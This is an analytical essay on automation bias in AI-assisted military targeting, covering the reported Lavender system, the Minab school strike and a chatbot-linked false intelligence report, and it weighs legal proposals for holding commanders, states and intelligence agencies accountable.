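The most-quoted figure for review time comes from an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, he wrote that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target early in the war, and sources said they mainly checked whether the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking the target's sex would catch very few of those errors, since a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass.

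The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict about what Lavender was, but both could be partly true about how targets were reviewed, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. The officers' admissions are more believable because they reflect badly on the officers, but the figure of 20 seconds is one person's recollection, not an average from a log.

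In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the reports about Lavender to illustrate a problem he distinguishes from automation bias. With automation bias, the commander can at least see the alternatives. In the triage trap, the software filters out the alternatives, including not striking, before the commander sees them. It presents one "best" target, which the commander can only approve or refuse.

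Talbert's example is one anecdote from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. Software monitoring hotel cameras missed a man who left by a side door with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. It ranked that camera's feed below others where it had more confident matches. An analyst caught the error only because another sensor, outside the software, suggested that the man had left. The analyst then rewound the video and recognized him by his uneven walk.

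Commanders have always depended on staff to discard options, so software did not create the problem of options that never reach them. Talbert accepts this and blames institutions that reward speed. He distinguishes this problem from automation bias, but the boundary is less sharp than he suggests, since errors of omission also start with something the machine failed to flag. His distinction is most useful for choosing a remedy. Warning commanders to be sceptical may help when the contrary evidence is on the screen, but it can't help them weigh an option they have never heard of. He argues that doctrine therefore has to require systems to show competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in their output, even if this takes longer.

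### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Reports of the death toll vary. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165. In September, Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. In November, O'Connor reported 156, including 120 children.

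Most accounts agree that the Americans used outdated information. The school had once been part of a military base, and according to a preliminary assessment that Klare describes, US intelligence maps did not show that it had become a civilian building. Gizmodo, summarising *The New York Times*, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, the military missed an analyst's note identifying the school, and the relevant databases were not connected.

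Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the Iran school strike. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said the same. Klare, however, says the preliminary assessment found that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Torpey reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg in September that over-reliance on AI was among a series of preventable failures.

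*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*) that US forces used Claude extensively in Iran but that it did not draw up target lists. Both companies have an interest in these denials. Officials have interests too, since they can protect the programme by blaming human error, or the people who approved the strike by blaming software.

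"Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" can both help explain the Minab strike. Someone failed to update a record, software may have carried that record onto a list of targets, and someone then approved the strike without finding out that the building was a school. Whether the strike would have happened without Maven is harder to answer, but there is good precedent for thinking it could have. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps and databases, and an intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the attack. Crootof (2026), a legal scholar, likewise compares Minab with mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021. Maven may still have made the error more likely by quickly processing an old record alongside a thousand others.

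If the account of the missed note is right, Minab looks more like the triage trap than the usual automation bias, because a commander can't give too little weight to a note that never appears on the screen. The account would also suggest a failure of the institution more than of one person's judgement. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. That decline began well before Maven could have caused it.

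The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November 2026, nearly nine months after the strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish them. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said the inquiry had sat with a military command for months. Leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally helps establish what went wrong.

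### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to a CNN story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The story rests on four anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated it in September 2026 without independent confirmation, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Raw Story in *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

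According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot misidentified material on board, and the analyst's report said that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air, according to long extracts from the story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

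If the account is accurate, the analyst made an error of commission much like those in the cockpit experiments. The officers who planned the boarding had what looked like an analyst's finding, and apparently learned only at the last moment that a chatbot had produced the central claim. A commander who knows that a score of 87 came from software can at least ask how often the software is wrong, but has no reason to ask when a machine's guess appears in an analyst's report. Someone did check in the end, perhaps because boarding a ship takes longer to prepare than a missile strike and the consequences of a mistake with China were so obvious.

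### Causes and secret logs

Investigators know from the sensor data Aegis recorded that the *Vincennes* crew misreported the airliner. Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending, but the data showed it climbing. Without the recording, investigators would most naturally have concluded that the system had given the crew bad information, and the case would now appear on lists of machine failures.

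The public has nothing comparable for Minab or Lavender. Incidents like these can show that a kind of failure is possible and that human approval of each strike isn't enough to prevent it, but they can't show how often it happens. Journalists hear about the school and the ship, but not about the nominations an officer correctly rejected or the strikes that did not go ahead after software warned of civilians. When an anonymous official uses a phrase such as "over-reliance", readers can't tell whether an officer ignored a warning, never received it, or had no time to look.

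Maven may already hold much of the missing evidence, if it records what each user opened and when. Investigators would want to know what was on the reviewer's screen, how long the file stayed open, whether the reviewer looked at the underlying images, and how many other nominations were waiting. They would also need the outcomes, because the log alone would not show whether a reviewer who rejects only one nomination in a hundred is approving nominations without thought or using very accurate software. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), no American rule requires an independent audit even after grave civilian harm.

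## Proposals to count known bias in judging reasonableness

Suppose investigators found from the logs of a mistaken strike that the officer who approved it had spent 20 seconds on the file, as nearly everyone else in the headquarters did with such files. The officer's lawyer could argue that this was reasonable, since an ordinary competent commander would also have trusted the software. A critic could reply that psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, so a reasonable commander would have guarded against it.

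The wording of the law allows both arguments. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given "all circumstances ruling at the time". Automation bias is one such circumstance. It may excuse an officer who has one minute and a score of 87 on the screen, but it may also count against whoever set that time limit, because a known bias is a reason to allow more time.

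### Over-trust and criminal guilt

The excuse is strongest in criminal law. Coco analyses the Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), under which war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. Someone who believes the software's report that a car is an enemy vehicle does not know that the people inside are civilians, and so does not intend to attack civilians. Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. Under the Statute, an honest mistake can excuse even if it is unreasonable, although judges may infer that a very unreasonable belief was not honestly held.

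The crime of launching an attack that causes clearly excessive civilian harm is no easier to prove. The accused must personally have judged that the harm would be excessive, and an officer who accepted a low casualty estimate from the software did not make that judgement. Coco writes about operators of autonomous weapons, but his reasoning also applies to decision-support software because a human authorises each attack in one of his scenarios.

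The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard would cover an officer who realised the software might be wrong and went ahead anyway, but not one whom automation bias had kept from noticing the risk. Negligence would cover both, because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Coco therefore suggests that lawmakers consider an offence of negligence, or one that requires no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes. He also suggests making operators explain in full why they approved a target. But a negligence offence aimed only at operators would punish the people with the least control over how quickly they have to work.

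A state can break the law of war without any individual being guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. It is harder to say which mistakes are violations. Lubin (2022), in *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency*, adopts the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's distinction between honest mistakes that are reasonable and honest mistakes that are not. An unreasonable mistake can put the state in breach even if nobody committed a war crime.

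Lubin argues that in practice states get away with calling both kinds accidents. In March 2017 American aircraft bombed a mosque complex near al-Jinah in Syria, killing 38 people. Some of the intelligence team knew it was a religious site, but the no-strike list did not record this and the person who authorised the attack did not know it. US Central Command acknowledged procedural errors but concluded that the strike was lawful. A United Nations commission of inquiry and Human Rights Watch interpreted the law differently, but Lubin thinks Article 57 as it stands is too vague to have made the United States liable.

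### What investigators would examine

Several legal scholars propose ways for the law to cover decisions made before an officer opens the file. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, stay within criminal law. They say that designers often build automation bias into a system. Their main proposal is to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders are criminally liable if they fail to act when they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes, and they have a duty to seek out reasonably available information. Investigators would therefore examine whether the commander knew the system's error rate, had anyone monitoring the system, and could stop it.

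This would require commanders to manage bias as a hazard rather than let them use it as an excuse, but it fits poorly with existing law. Coco points out that, on the orthodox view, command responsibility requires human subordinates who have committed crimes. Software can't commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed one.

Scharf and Bazzy also propose liability as an accessory, relying on the ICC's 2014 conviction of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. But Katanga knowingly helped a group that meant to commit crimes, whereas a headquarters misled by its software has no such purpose. Scharf and Bazzy want the court to accept a lower standard of intent, which a person meets by foreseeing a risk and accepting it. ICC judges rejected that standard in a 2009 decision that Coco cites. Scharf and Bazzy openly call for judges to adapt the law, and their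 proposals would require a large change to it.

Christopher Lin, a US Army lawyer, argues in *AI-Augmented Targeting and Reining in the Law of the Horse* that commanders are so likely to rely on the machine when deciding whether to use force that the reliance may be unavoidable. He says that what the military did earlier in the targeting process therefore has to justify this reliance. In his view, commanders should still question an output when there are signs that it is wrong.

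Under Lin's approach, investigators would ask what the force knew about the system before giving it to commanders. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, lists evidence they might want, including where the data came from, how the model performs in different contexts, and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Such evidence is useful when the software identifies what a building is, but much less useful when it predicts what an enemy intends, which nobody can check in advance. Lin's approach therefore suits the duty to verify targets better than it suits proportionality, which depends on a forecast of military advantage. It also requires somebody to have checked the system before commanders received it. Dorsey notes that people often tolerate errors in decision-support systems because they expect a human to correct them later. A target could therefore go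 unverified if testers and commanders each rely on the other to check it.

Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) observes that most writing on this subject focuses on the operator's time, knowledge and biases. Wolf looks for precautions elsewhere, and divides verification into stages. The force decides which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, then chooses a method for sorting potential targets into those classes and the features to sort them by. It then sorts them, and identifies and locates each target.

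Investigators could use these stages to find errors that the final reviewer did not cause. The Lavender system, for example, reportedly gave Gaza's residents a rating from 1 to 100 and nominated those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold would probably add more civilians to the list, however carefully the reviewers worked. Applying Wolf's scheme to automation bias extends the scheme, because it can reduce the errors that reach a biased reviewer but provides no standard for judging that reviewer.

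*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) directly addresses bias, together with speed, scale and system error, under the duty to take precautions in attack. The broadest precaution is constant care to spare civilians. Article 57 requires this care throughout military operations, whereas its duty to verify applies to those who plan or decide on an attack. An investigator could therefore use the duty of constant care to examine a decision made months before any particular attack, such as how many nominations each reviewer has to clear in a shift. But nobody has settled how much care the duty requires.

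Lubin would create a separate standard for the institution that supplies the intelligence, because commanders are too far from that work to supervise it. The state's intelligence services would have to do everything they could to verify targets and minimise harm. Investigators would examine whether analysts had more than one source, whether anyone argued against the conclusion, and whether the agency kept and disclosed its records. Lubin suggests a rebuttable presumption that neither aerial surveillance nor intercepted signals is enough on its own to justify an attack. He expects more from rich states than from poor ones. A state that failed to meet the standard would pay compensation.

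Lubin writes about intelligence failure in general, so applying his standard to automation bias is also an extension, though a natural one. He warns of false confidence in new surveillance tools and thinks trust in them should grow only as they build up a record. His presumption would need some adjusting for software that combines many sources, since an analyst could "corroborate" a nomination with the same drone video that the software used.

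Others think existing law is sufficient if forces follow good procedures. The "law of the horse" in Lin's title is a joke by the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued that general legal principles can govern new technologies without special rules. Lin doubts they are enough here. Israel's defence of its systems resembles Easterbrook's argument. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, the Israeli military uses AI only for the early intelligence work on a target, and later steps include corroboration and review by legal advisers.

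The text of the law is probably sufficient. A reasonable commander uses the information reasonably available, which now includes the well-documented tendency of reviewers to defer to machines. But a list of procedural steps does not show that they catch errors. If the officers who described Lavender were telling the truth, their headquarters also had a review step that took about 20 seconds.

### Who chose the pace

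An invented example shows why investigators should look beyond the person who approved a strike. Software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Unhurried reviewers spend 30 minutes on each target and catch 80% of the wrong ones. Hurried reviewers spend one minute on each and catch 20%. Both groups approve every correct nomination, and every approval leads to a strike.

| | Unhurried review | Hurried review |
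|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations caught | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Wrong strikes | 10 | 40 |
| Approvals that are correct | 99% | 96% |
| Total reviewing time | 500 hours | 17 hours |

Any nomination has a 95% chance of being correct before anyone looks at it, and the hurried review raises that by only one percentage point. Yet a hurried officer can truthfully say that each approval was very likely to be right, and a court that examined the approvals one at a time might find every one reasonable. The 30 additional wrong strikes can be seen only by looking at the whole list. Whoever set the pace is best placed to foresee them, and it is that person's reasonableness that is most in question.

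The slower review takes about 483 more hours of work, or 16 hours for each wrong strike avoided. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could do that extra work in roughly a day. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Lubin quotes, ties the certainty required before an attack to what a force can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. By that standard, 96% is hard to defend for a list of barracks and bridges if another day of review would have reached 99%. It is easier to defend for mobile missile launchers that could fire or disappear within minutes.

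Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but that a force must not "manufacture the very time pressure" it later cites as an excuse. Under this argument, if a force chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time to verify targets, the lack of time does not excuse its failure to verify them. Human Rights Watch also wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. The paper supports its argument about time pressure with legal scholarship but cites no court ruling for it. The principle is familiar from ordinary law, however. English courts, for example, have convicted drivers who fell asleep at the wheel, on the ground that they should have stopped when they felt tired.

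The argument is weaker when the enemy creates the pressure. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little time because they believed a missile was coming at them, not because a headquarters wanted more strikes. Even in that case, investigators could ask who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment or the right training.

A force can also find out how many errors its reviewers catch. Airport security managers test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans, and a headquarters could insert known errors into exercises that closely imitate its real workload. A commander who had the results could not claim that the additional wrong strikes caused by missed errors were unforeseeable. A commander who never asked for such a test would have trouble showing that they had met the duty to seek information that Scharf and Bazzy describe.

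States have committed to much less than this. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls for training that helps personnel to "mitigate the risk of automation bias", though training had only modest effects in the cockpit experiments. A state that endorses the Declaration can hardly claim later that the bias was unknown, but the text does not settle the legal consequences when a trained officer still defers to the machine. The Declaration also calls for "appropriate care" in using military AI. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as requiring conscious decisions for each context, informed by how the system works and what the user knows about the target.

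UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 of December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for that meeting, Human Rights Watch complained that the declarations and summit documents so far rely on abstract language about "responsibility". It suggested that states discuss how the rules on precautions in attack apply to military AI, which implies that they have not yet agreed on this.

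### Objections

Hindsight can distort any inquiry into a mistaken strike. Once investigators know that a building was a school, 20 seconds of review looks reckless, though a review of the same length may have preceded a lawful strike. Judging the pace of review avoids much of this problem, because the force could have known the likely error rate before the first strike, and the judgement is the same for strikes that turned out well. Coco's negligence offence is more vulnerable to hindsight, since prosecutors would probably bring charges only after a disaster.

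Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because outside investigators will rarely see a system's test results. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that they use these tools lawfully. Lubin would let investigators assume the worst about evidence that a state withholds. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered itself entitled to do this when Eritrea refused to disclose information about its targeting. But the two countries had created the commission in their peace agreement, and few states at war accept such a body. For most strikes, the only investigators with access work for the government that carried them out. Even they may struggle if the software has changed since the strike, as Scharf and Bazzy warn, so forces should at least keep a copy of the version they used.

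Armed forces can also reply that delay kills people. A rocket launcher that survives while reviewers check a file may hit a town that evening. Lubin accepts that sudden opportunities justify acting on less evidence, but notes that forces typically plan air strikes days, weeks or months ahead. A force that claims urgency should therefore be able to show which targets would have escaped or done harm during a longer review. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) notes that greater speed and scale are major incentives for adopting these systems, but a general wish for speed does not show that a particular strike was urgent.

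Deferring to the machine is sometimes reasonable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software labels vehicles as civilian or military correctly 98% of the time and an officer working alone does so 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the software will be right in about 84% of their disagreements. An officer who overrules it on instinct will usually replace a correct label with a wrong one. Coco also warns that training people to distrust machines could itself cause accidents.

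Guarding against bias therefore can't mean second-guessing every output. But the software's average performance can hide conditions in which it does badly, as Maven reportedly once did in poor weather. An officer may also have information the software lacks, such as an analyst's note from the previous evening. Lin's approach allows for both possibilities, because earlier testing justifies relying on the software in general and specific signs of error justify departing from it.

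### The proposals applied to Minab

American forces apparently hit the school in Minab because they were using outdated information, and the proposals would lead investigators to different people. Under the rules Coco describes, an officer who honestly believed the building was military would probably not have committed a war crime, however careless the belief. Under Scharf and Bazzy's approach, investigators would ask whether commanders should have known that, as one report alleges, the relevant databases were not connected. Under Lin's, they would ask whether anyone had checked the old record before software used it. Under Wolf's, they would look for the stage at which the building kept its military classification.

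Lubin's standard fits the reported facts most closely. At al-Jinah, too, people inside the system knew what the building was, but that knowledge did not stop the strike. Lubin also describes a 2019 Israeli strike in Deir al-Balah, in Gaza, that killed a family of eight at a site the military had listed as a target and never reviewed for changes. None of these failures required a commander to trust a machine too much, so the state's duty to verify the target would be a better basis for a case over Minab than automation bias.

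Time pressure would be a poor defence. The strike came on the first morning of a campaign whose start the United States and Israel had chosen, and the school was a fixed site. If staff had prepared the target in advance, they had time to recheck it. Even if software added it to the list that morning, someone still chose to strike it before anyone had checked.
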